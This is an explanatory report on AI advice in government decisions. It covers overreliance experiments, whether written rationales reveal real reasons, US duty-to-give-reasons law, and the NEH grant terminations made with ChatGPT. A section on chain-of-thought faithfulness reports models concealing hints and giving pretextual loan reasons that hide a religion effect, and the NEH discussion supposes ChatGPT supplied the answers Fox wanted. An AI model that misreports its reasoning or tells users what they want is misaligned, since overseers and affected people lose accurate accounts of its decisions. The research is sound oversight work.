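But across all the questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, the two groups did equally well, at 56 and 57 per cent. Because a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, a rough calculation puts the success rate when the AI was right at about 72 per cent for workers who saw the advice at once and 67 per cent for those in the forcing designs. The forcing designs apparently made people reject good advice too.

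People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and some workers benefited more than others. On questions the AI got wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent among workers who enjoy effortful thinking. The rise among the rest, from 3 to 6 per cent, could be chance. A ministry that introduces such a form is likely to get complaints, and the form may be least useful to the staff who most need help.

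That experiment is now old, and its AI suggested ingredients instead of writing persuasive briefings. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested similar ideas in three experiments with people in Germany recruited online. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, a task that border guards do every day. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

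In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer immediately or could press a key to see it. When they had the choice, they asked for it in about 27 per cent of cases. Their overall accuracy was no better than when they always saw the answer, and they did slightly worse on the pairs that the AI got right, because they often hadn't seen its answer.

In the second, 77 people always saw the AI's answer but could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for it in about 13 per cent of cases, apparently when they doubted the AI, and then followed its advice less. This mainly hurt their accuracy when the advice was right. An official who opens the sources because she already distrusts the briefing may likewise become more sceptical without becoming more accurate.

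The third experiment most resembles writing down a view before reading the briefing. The 86 participants judged some pairs with the AI's answer in front of them. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The figures below are the published percentages converted into errors per 1,000 pairs.

| Type of error | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
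|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer from the AI | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the AI's mistake independently | not counted separately | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference between the totals is small enough to be due to chance. Answering first protected people from wrong advice that they saw, but nothing warned a person who had independently made the same mistake as the AI. That could easily happen in the licence case. If Lindqvist had read the newspaper article beforehand, her first view would have rested on the same misleading photograph as the assistant's.

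People were also reluctant to give up their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 44 per cent of the time, although the published figures imply that the AI was right in about 64 per cent of these cases. They rejected roughly 41 per cent of the correct advice they saw. Tetlock's work on commitment suggests one remedy, which is to label the official's first view as provisional and not show it to her superiors, so that she can change it without losing face.

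### What scepticism costs

Tetlock and Mellers explain why reducing one kind of error so often increases the other. They imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm at the faintest sign, one only when the evidence is overwhelming, and one is in between. The first misses few weapons programmes but accuses many innocent countries, and the second does the reverse. Unless accountability changes how analysts handle information, or what information they get, it only changes how much evidence they need before raising the alarm.

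The same reasoning applies to advice. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *r*, and a new form makes officials reject *w* more of the wrong advice and *v* more of the right advice, both as shares. The change in the share of correct decisions is:

gain = (1 − r) × w − r × v

An AI that is right 92.5 per cent of the time gets 75 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong. If having to write down reasons makes officials reject an extra 20 per cent of those 75, it corrects 15 decisions. If it also makes them reject an extra 2 per cent of the 925 right recommendations, it spoils 18 or 19. The officials then make slightly more wrong decisions overall, even though the rejection rate rose ten times as much for wrong recommendations as for right ones.

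As models improve, general scepticism does less good and more harm, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject. With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, the same form would correct 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 and make 15 correct ones wrong.

Some errors are more serious than others, though. If accepting wrong advice to launch a missile is a hundred times worse than rejecting right advice to launch one, a form that makes commanders reject more of both is worth having. The ministry should decide which error is worse before it designs the form. Questions that help officials tell good advice from bad, such as "When was the photograph taken?", would be even better than questions that only slow them down.

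### When the machine supplies the reasons

A language model can give a recommendation along with a fluent argument for it, which the official can use as her own. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology consultancy's summary from August 2026, describes an experiment by researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. The researchers had 228 experienced evaluators judge nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw a model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four experts.

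Evaluators who didn't see the model's recommendation agreed with it 54 per cent of the time, while those who saw it agreed about 75 per cent of the time, whether or not it came with reasons. The recommendation alone brought decisions closer to the experts', but adding reasons removed that improvement. The reasons did the most harm when the model recommended rejection, because evaluators then rejected more entries that the experts wanted to keep. Okoone doesn't give the error rates, so it's hard to tell how large the harm was.

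The researchers think that people mistake fluent reasons for sound ones and stop checking. The experiment tested reading reasons, not writing them, but an official who has to write a rationale after reading the model's argument can paste that argument in. The record then looks thorough, although she may have done no thinking of her own. Software can compare her rationale with the model's raw output in the log and flag long passages that match. This check would miss a paraphrase, and a match isn't always a fault, since the model's reasons may be right.

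Officials can avoid some of this by writing their reasons first, because they can't copy an argument they haven't seen. The ministry could also ask the model for the best case on each side. Okoone reports that the researchers propose testing such paired arguments, so there are no results yet.

### Who took part in these experiments

Very little of this evidence comes from people who hold power. Skitka's 80 participants and the 52 in the combat task were students. Buçinca and Kokje's experiments together used 442 people recruited online, most of them paid by the hour or the task to judge meals or faces. The pilots and the 228 evaluators had relevant experience, but no experiment described here tested ministers, generals or chief executives.

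Senior decision-makers might do better than these participants because they know their field and have staff to check things. They might also do worse, since they have less time per decision and have often taken a position in public, which is when bolstering sets in. Tetlock told Beck that there is a big gap between the laboratory and the world, where politicians are expert at presenting rigidity as principle. The direction of the laboratory results is probably a fair guide for a caseworker who handles dozens of AI recommendations a day, but closer to a guess for a cabinet minister.

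### Reasons only for disagreeing

Many organisations ask reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with an AI recommendation. This saves time because disagreement is usually less common than agreement. The reasons may also reveal a recurring fault in the model or a reviewer's prejudice. Okoone recommends that reviewers record why they disagree with an AI recommendation, but doesn't recommend anything similar for reviewers who agree.

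If reviewers must write down reasons only when they depart from a recommendation, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Suppose a caseworker sees 40 recommendations a day and doubts ten of them, and each written departure takes ten minutes. Acting on all her doubts would take 100 minutes, while ignoring them would take no extra time. If she overrides a recommendation that turns out to have been right, the file also contains a signed statement of her mistake, whereas if she accepts a wrong one, she can blame the model. The rule therefore encourages her to accept recommendations she doubts, which human review is supposed to prevent.

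American courts have used a rule of this kind with pretrial risk scores, which estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. A New Jersey judge who departs from the recommendation has to explain why. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider the scores and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason, but a few words were enough.

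Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail after the law, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

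So the asymmetric rule didn't make Kentucky's judges accept the score automatically. Writing "flight risk" takes seconds, and that small effort probably mattered less to judges than the fear of releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. A judge who does so can expect public anger, while hardly anyone notices a person who stayed in jail needlessly. The law changed several things at once, however, so nobody can isolate the effect of requiring reasons. A score is also less persuasive than a page of argument, and judges are more independent than most caseworkers, who may find it harder to reject a recommendation.

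A fairer rule would require the same paperwork whether an official follows the software's recommendation or overrules it. The caseworker's software could pick ten of the 40 files at random and tell her, before she sees the recommendation, that she must write full reasons for those ten. This would take the same 100 minutes. She would write one line for each of the other 30 files, so that people who lose a benefit still get some explanation. Officials who make only a few large decisions don't need a sample. If Lindqvist decides two licence cases a week, she has time to write reasons for following the assistant as well as for overruling it.

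## Does a written rationale state the reasons that moved the decision?

A written rationale probably often states the reasons that moved the decision, but nobody, including its author, can tell from the text alone. Lindqvist wrote that the photograph and the two missing cameras persuaded her to suspend licence 7731. Perhaps the briefing's firm wording decided it, or a scandal last year over a licence she had left in place, and she might not know. She may then have looked through the case for facts that would justify a suspension, found two good ones and sincerely reported them. This is after-the-fact rationalisation, and making her sign the form won't prevent it because she isn't lying.

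### Explaining choices they never made

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a classic study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

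In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the average share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

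Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it. The explanation is right if the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and otherwise wrong. A photograph of a soldier holding the camera is a plausible reason to suspend a licence, but the order of the options in a briefing is not, so an official would probably never report it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in general.

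In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen picture and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 cases, he used a card trick to hand over the other picture instead.

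People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at once. The researchers put total detection at no more than 26 per cent, including cases where people said afterwards that something had been wrong. Swaps were no easier to spot when the two faces were very different. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

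Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. A more serious limit is that choosing between two faces takes seconds and has no consequences, so people may have had no real reasons to remember. The licence file also guards against a literal swap, because it states exactly what Lindqvist decided. But the experiment does show that confidence and detail in an explanation aren't evidence that it's true.

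### People who did know their reasons

The best recent evidence that people can report what drove their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. They then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers estimated each feature's actual influence from the choices and measured how well the two correlated, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average correlation was 0.80 in one version and 0.86 in another, but fell to 0.57 when people chose between real films.

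Observers saw all of someone's choices and were paid to guess how much that person valued each feature. They did worse, averaging about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The choosers therefore seem to have known something about themselves that observers couldn't work out. But individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no personality or ability test the researchers tried predicted who would be accurate.

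The two sets of results can be reconciled. Morris and colleagues listed the nine features for participants and told them at the start to watch how they chose. The 1977 studies tested influences that nobody would think to consider. Lindqvist may therefore report fairly well how she weighed the photograph against the missing cameras, but not know that the tone of the page or the hour of the day also affected her.

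### When the AI supplies the words

An AI briefing adds influences of this second kind. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people recruited online read a short story and complete two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They then measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion and, for comparison, did the same for texts by people who had never seen it.

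The effect was clearest in the analytical task, where the suggestion was a complete answer. The overlap in vocabulary rose from 0.104 to 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the match in sentiment (how positive or negative the sentences were) rose from 0.070 to 0.147. Sentence structure also moved closer to the AI's. In the creative task, where people saw only bullet points, only the match in sentiment clearly changed. These shifts are small, and the researchers treat their statistics as exploratory. They didn't test whether the suggestions changed anyone's conclusions.

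Participants described the influence differently. Of the 37 who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned wording. An official could likewise believe that she took only the facts from a briefing and wrote the reasons herself, even though her reasons repeat its alarm. A reviewer would struggle to prove this from one file, because two people writing about the same case will use many of the same words. The researchers could subtract that resemblance, but a ministry usually can't, because it rarely has a second official who decided the same case without the briefing.

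She could also ask the model to write the whole rationale. Welzel and Vincent excluded seven of their original 54 participants for using outside tools against instructions. They also cite an estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd-workers, people paid for small online tasks, use language models for writing tasks. This evidence isn't about officials, but an official who must fill in a box that perhaps nobody will read faces much the same temptation.

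A model has no access to Lindqvist's actual reasons. It can only write, from the file, what would normally justify a suspension, so it is an observer, like the people who guessed at someone else's taste in homes. It could write an equally fluent case for leaving the licence in place. The model's draft may still help her if she corrects it, but the ministry should log that request too, including the time. If she sent a prompt such as "give me reasons for a 60-day suspension" after she had decided, an investigator could then see that the model was asked to justify a decision already made.

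### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

The log may also include the model's account of how it reached its recommendation. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. A common test is to add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

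*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found admissions of using such hints in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's own tests of 12 open-weight models, the rate ranged from about 40 to 90 per cent. A keyword search found admissions in roughly 87.5 per cent of the thinking text but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a ministry that saves only the answer would lose most of them. The rates are also uncertain, because three ways of judging the same cases gave results almost 13 percentage points apart.

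Ordering the model to disclose everything doesn't solve the problem. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials, whether or not they followed it. When told to look for hints and report them, they always did, but they also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that contained none, and got more answers wrong. Models followed hints about what a trusted user believed 45.5 per cent of the time, which made these hints the most dangerous. The note in Moreno's file that she "prefers firm recommendations" is a similar cue.

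The closest test to government work is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models decided on job, loan and university applications. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, describing the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, describing the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. It mentioned religion in neither case. Across 2,500 applications, a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision flipped, the model gave religion as a factor only 12.4 per cent of the time.

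AI models can also show a version of choice blindness. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two small models that could either use a software tool or answer without one. A simple program could usually predict the choice from a model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered that state to push the model toward the opposite choice. One model, asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, had correctly said that it couldn't. After the change, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

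Sometimes the written reasoning does help produce the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that two large models often settled on an answer early when the question was easy, but worked it out in their reasoning when the question was hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't get the answer without it. The reasoning behind a difficult briefing may therefore be more informative than the reasoning behind a quiz answer, although it can still omit something that mattered. All these tests used models from early 2026 or before, and the rates vary too much between models for a ministry to assume that any of them applies to the model it uses.

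An investigator should treat the model's explanation as a lead to check. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which the investigator changes the factor cited as decisive and sees whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. In the licence case, the investigator would remove the photograph and replay the briefing.

### Four ways to check a human rationale

Nobody can rerun Lindqvist's decision, so the ministry has to collect evidence about her reasons at the time. It could withhold the briefing until she has saved two or three lines on what she would do, why, and how sure she is. A reviewer can then compare these lines with her final rationale. If she switched from a warning letter to a suspension, the rationale should explain what changed her mind. If both mention the photograph, she didn't get that reason from the briefing, although she may have got it from the same newspaper.

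A written record of someone's first view is more reliable than their memory of it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote an essay against their own opinion and, as often happens, moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. This supports writing the first view down, though the experiment did not test AI advice. The first view may itself be a rationalisation, and the face-matching experiments suggested that people can be slow to give it up.

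A stored edit history shows which sentences Lindqvist typed, which she pasted, and whether she added the reasons before or after the decision. Welzel and Vincent tried something similar with four students, using an editor that displayed how much their draft resembled the AI text they had consulted. One student noticed the similarity bar jump when she pasted text. Another concluded that he could rely on the AI more. Four students is a very small sample, and knowing where Lindqvist's words came from doesn't establish what convinced her. She could also retype a paragraph of AI text by hand, and the history would show it as typed.

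Lindqvist's rationale already includes the third check, a statement of what would change the decision: she will lift the suspension if inspectors find all 40 cameras. If they find them all and she keeps the suspension, something else probably influenced her decision. But people are no better at predicting their own reactions than at explaining them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing passage from a novel, with or without certain descriptions. Students who hadn't read the descriptions predicted that they would have made the passage more moving, and those who had read them mostly agreed, but the descriptions made no difference to the ratings. Lindqvist's statement is still useful because events can prove it wrong, but only if the inspection takes place.

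The most direct evidence supports questioning by a reviewer, provided the reviewer asks the right questions. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After some choices, an interviewer kept the picture face down and helped the student relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked, for example, which part of a face had caught their eye first, but never why they had chosen it. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 when they only had to give their reasons.

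The interviewer knew which pictures were swapped and could have revealed something, though the researchers checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. The interviews also took 17 to 45 minutes, for choices that had taken about three seconds. A ministry could make time for such interviews after a few major decisions, provided the reviewer comes the same day and asks what Lindqvist read first and what she thought next. The question already on the form, "Why did you suspend the licence?", invites the same rationalisation.

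### What reasons are good for if they aren't causes

A stated reason can be useful even if it played no part in the decision. Lindqvist's rationale commits her to the claims that condition 4 allows suspension where diversion is likely, and that this photograph and two missing cameras make it likely. The exporter can show that the photograph is too old, a lawyer can check whether condition 4 allows suspension on that ground, and the next exporter with two missing cameras can ask why it was treated the same way or differently. None of them needs to know how Lindqvist actually reached her decision.

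This argument is strong when the question is whether the decision was justified, but weaker when people want to know what the official will do next or whether she was biased. A court that suspects a contrived reason may also want to know the real one. In the loan applications, each file would pass a review on its own, because debt is a respectable reason to refuse a loan and good credit is a respectable reason to grant one. A reviewer would see the problem only by comparing the two files.

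A ministry can do the same with its officials if it keeps enough rationales. Suppose Lindqvist always cites missing equipment, but over 100 cases her suspensions follow the buyer's country more closely than the number of items missing. That would be a good reason to question her, but it wouldn't prove bias, because equipment may go missing more often in some countries. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by varying each feature of the homes separately, which a ministry can't do with real exporters. But it could give several officials the same invented case with only the country changed, and compare their decisions and written reasons.

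## Do such records satisfy the duty to give reasons in United States law?

A decision record can help a US agency meet its duty to give reasons, but keeping one isn't enough. The rationale in it can serve as the agency's reasons if the official with legal authority wrote or adopted it when she made the decision. A court may use the log as evidence, perhaps against the agency, but the log can't serve as the agency's reasons.

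The duty comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act doesn't require full written reasons for every decision. But a court can't uphold a decision if it can't follow the reasoning, so an agency that expects a lawsuit has to explain its decision. The Act doesn't cover companies, the president's own decisions, or those of commanders in the field in wartime.

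### What courts look for

Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the APA. But if licence 7731 were American and the exporter could sue under the APA, four Supreme Court cases would shape the lawsuit.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the financial regulator had stopped company insiders from profiting on shares they bought during a reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that the earlier court rulings the regulator relied on didn't support its order, and refused to consider whether some other reason might. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, two lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, points out that a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it, and that the agency must disclose those grounds clearly. So once the photograph is discredited, the government's lawyers can't defend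 the suspension with the 2023 risk assessment, which Lindqvist never mentioned. But winning on this point may not help the exporter for long. The regulator in *Chenery* reconsidered, reached the same result with better reasons, and won in 1947.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the transport secretary had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without explaining why no other route would do, and the government defended him with statements written for the lawsuit. The Court rejected those statements as after-the-fact rationalisations and ordered a review based on the full record before the secretary when he decided. Lower courts now commonly define that record as everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". Lindqvist never saw the model's low-confidence warning, but Moreno did, and she made Lindqvist's page from the text that contained it. The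 exporter could argue that Lindqvist had therefore considered the full output indirectly.

The usual test of the reasoning itself comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency fails it if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts the evidence, or gives an implausible explanation. The regulators in that case had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, but they hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. Lindqvist did consider an alternative, the warning letter. But she didn't ask when the photograph was taken, even after her legal adviser had called the evidence thin. A court might well hold that against her, since even an honest mistake can be arbitrary.

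In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court accepted that the evidence could have supported the decision but rejected the stated reason as contrived. Officials may have other motives alongside a genuine reason, so the exporter would need to show more than that Lindqvist was thinking about a past scandal. A logged request for "reasons for a 60-day suspension", sent after she had decided, would help the exporter's case but wouldn't be conclusive, since officials often ask lawyers to write up decisions they have already made.

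### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research and public projects in subjects such as history and literature. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on 7 May 2026, describes in detail how officials chose which grants to end.

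NEH staff had first rated grants by their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, then took over. Neither had experience in government or in managing grants. Fox looked for more grants to end among those staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no.

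That limit allows about 20 words, which is hardly enough to give a reason rather than a label. Fox didn't define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT returned "yes" for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, an edition of surviving Roman laws, and a museum of ornamental metalwork. It also returned "yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but "no" for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets he used to pick grants for termination. The government couldn't identify any case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant.

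The law gives authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair, then Michael McDonald, in an acting role. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced the explanations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that funding should continue wherever the "DEI Rationale" made clear that a project had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name as the signature and sent them from outside NEH's email system. One version gave every recipient the same reasons: the grant no longer suited the agency's priorities, did not meet its own terms, and stood in the way of redirecting money to the president's agenda. It didn't mention AI or discuss the particular project.

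When grantees sued, the government produced 27 documents as the administrative record. They all came from NEH, and none showed the selection criteria, the keyword searches or the use of AI. On 18 December 2025, more than eight months after the first letters, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents and listed others it was withholding as privileged. McMahon found that the government hadn't searched in good faith and that the court had been wrongly told the record was complete.

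The prompt, the answers, some emails and sworn testimony were enough for the plaintiffs to win. McMahon calls the tool only "ChatGPT" and doesn't rely on a replay or on proof of which version answered. The testimony was essential, because even a perfect log of Fox's session couldn't have shown that McDonald knew nothing about it. A decision record would have exposed the problem much sooner if it had required the legal decision-maker to write the reasons and state what advice he had used.

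McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them. Models tend to follow hints, and the words "at all" favor a yes, but she cites no experiment. Someone could test the idea by giving the same model the same descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI, and counting how many answers changed.

### What the judgment rests on

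Accounts of the case differ on whether the judge found the terminations arbitrary. She didn't. Her judgment rests on three grounds:

- The terminations violated the First Amendment by penalising grants for the viewpoints they seemed to express and for their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the equal protection guarantee of the Fifth Amendment by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants.
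- DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, lists the same three. The confusion is understandable, because the plaintiffs did argue that the terminations were arbitrary, and an earlier ruling gave them some support. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, McMahon found in 2025 that they were likely to prove violations of both the First Amendment and the APA. She explains in the 2026 opinion that she had found an APA violation likely only to the extent that it followed from the constitutional one.

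She left the APA claims undecided in 2026 because it was unclear whether her court could hear them. The government argued that disputes over terminated grants are contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but has no general power to reverse an agency's decision. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 partly supported the government. Even with a complete record, a grantee whose only complaint is bad reasoning may therefore struggle to find a court that can both examine the reasons and undo the decision.

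One of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), has its own appeal before the federal appeals court for New York. It concerns McMahon's 2025 dismissal of claims about closed NEH offices and cancelled programmes, so it isn't a government challenge to the 2026 judgment.

Two rulings in the litigation matter most for the design of decision records. The December order applied the "whole record" rule to AI material and treated its absence from the record as a serious gap. The May opinion rejected the government's argument that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. When officials adopt an AI's classifications, McMahon writes, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". That ruling concerns the Constitution, but it would be odd to let an agency disown the same text when a court asks for its reasons under the APA. Other judges may find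 her reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's rulings don't bind them.

### Three words on AI in the medical research cases

Six months before McMahon's December order, Judge William Young in Massachusetts faced a similar question about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had cancelled medical research grants. Researchers and a group of states sued separately, and both asked the court to make NIH complete its record. In the states' case, Young (2025) answered the part of the request about AI with "AI Use: Allowed" in *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*. Young (2025) gave the same answer in the researchers' case.

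Neither order describes the AI material requested or gives a reason for including it. Their wording could cover anything from the name of a tool to every prompt and answer. The orders are evidence that a judge thought AI use could belong in the record, but they give an agency little guidance on what to save.

The same orders denied a request for metadata, the data that can show who created or changed a file and when, though Young left the plaintiffs free to seek it later for claims outside the APA. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on logs, because the time of an edit or a prompt is also metadata. An agency might have to produce the text of an AI briefing but not the details showing that someone requested it after the decision.

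The AI material had little time to affect the outcome. Young issued the orders on 12 June 2025. The next day NIH filed more documents, with page numbers running to nearly 2,700, and certified its records as complete (NIH, *Defendants Notice of Production of Administrative Record*, 2025). On 16 June Young ruled that the government's directives were arbitrary and capricious and the terminations "void and illegal" (Waldman, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, 2025). In August the Supreme Court suspended his order on the terminations but left in place his ruling against the guidance behind them. An appeals court heard the case in January 2026, a week after a partial settlement, and seemed to doubt the government's claim that new guidance had made the lawsuits pointless (Law360, *American Public Health Association, et al v. National Institutes of Health*).

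### How much must an agency explain about its AI?

Agencies that base a rule on a mathematical model, for example of how pollution spreads, already have to explain the model's assumptions and defend them if challenged. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that relies on a language model in making rules should likewise explain how it chose, developed and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs, and why it considers them reliable. Fox could have explained his prompt, but he had no definition of DEI and no checks to describe.

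Ascher and Lewis analyze an extreme case in which a model proposes a rule, justifies it and answers the public's objections, while humans approve the result almost unread. A DOGE proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated plan to repeal regulations, and 0.01 seconds of review per public comment, or less than 17 minutes for 100,000 comments. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional, accept that agencies may never work this way, and leave more modest uses of AI for later.

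The comparison with mathematical models is weaker for those modest uses. A pollution model gives the agency a figure it can't easily get any other way, so the figure's reliability depends on the model. A licence briefing points to documents that Lindqvist can read for herself. If she reads the embassy note and finds that two cameras are missing, her reason is sound whichever model found the note. Courts don't normally ask an agency to justify its choice of search engine or the training of its junior staff.

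That reply works only for what the briefing contains. Lindqvist can't tell from the embassy note whether the search missed a later inspection that found both cameras. The more an agency relies on AI to decide what it doesn't need to read, the stronger the case for requiring the agency to explain how the system selects documents and how often it misses an important one.

The legal scholars Coglianese, Orbea and Froude would treat AI summaries differently from substantive uses of AI. Older law gives this distinction some support. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, but that subordinates may sift and analyse it first. However, Ascher and Lewis quote an appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" of public comments may breach the duty to consider those comments. On this view, an agency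 could use an AI summary as it would use a staff memo, and if someone claimed the summary was skewed, a court could compare it with the logged sources.

It is hard to decide which uses count as summaries. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and he had formally asked only for a short description of each project's link to DEI. In practice, the answer determined what happened to the grant. An agency that wanted to avoid explaining its AI could describe almost any use as summarising. A better test would be whether a person read the underlying material before deciding. The log can help if it records which documents the official opened, although the official may have opened a document without reading it.

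### When the supplier won't explain

Even a willing agency may be unable to explain a closed model. It can disclose its own prompts, its tests and the version name the supplier gave it. It usually can't disclose the training data or the weights, and its contract may forbid it to publish the supplier's confidential information. The "Model and System Dossier" that *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes would lack the same information unless agencies secured it when they bought the system.

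A judge can protect trade secrets by letting the other side's lawyers and experts examine confidential material on condition that they don't pass it on. This works when the material is useful, such as test results or the supplier's hidden system prompt. It helps less with the model's weights, because an expert still can't tell from billions of numbers why the model recommended suspending a licence. In most disputes, the court would learn more from the agency's own tests on similar cases.

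A 2017 case about Houston school teachers suggests another answer. The school district had scored teachers with a private company's secret formula, and they could lose their jobs because of their scores. A federal judge let the teachers pursue a claim that they were denied a fair process because they couldn't check their scores. He didn't order the company to reveal its formula, reasoning that if secrecy makes a fair process impossible, the remedy is to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secret alone. The case concerned the Constitution's guarantee of due process, not the APA, but the principle would suit both. A supplier may keep its secrets, and the agency then bears the risk that it can't defend a decision based on them.

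### Are prompts and drafts part of the record?

The main argument against putting prompts in the record is that they are part of an official's thinking. In another *Morgan* decision, in 1941, the Supreme Court said the plaintiffs' lawyers shouldn't have questioned the agriculture secretary about how he had reached his decision. Courts review the reasons an agency gives, and they generally presume that officials acted properly. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, went further and held that deliberative documents written before a decision aren't part of the administrative record, so the agency doesn't have to list them. Officials also say they need privacy to test bad ideas and be frank with one another, although whether secrecy has that effect is a separate question.

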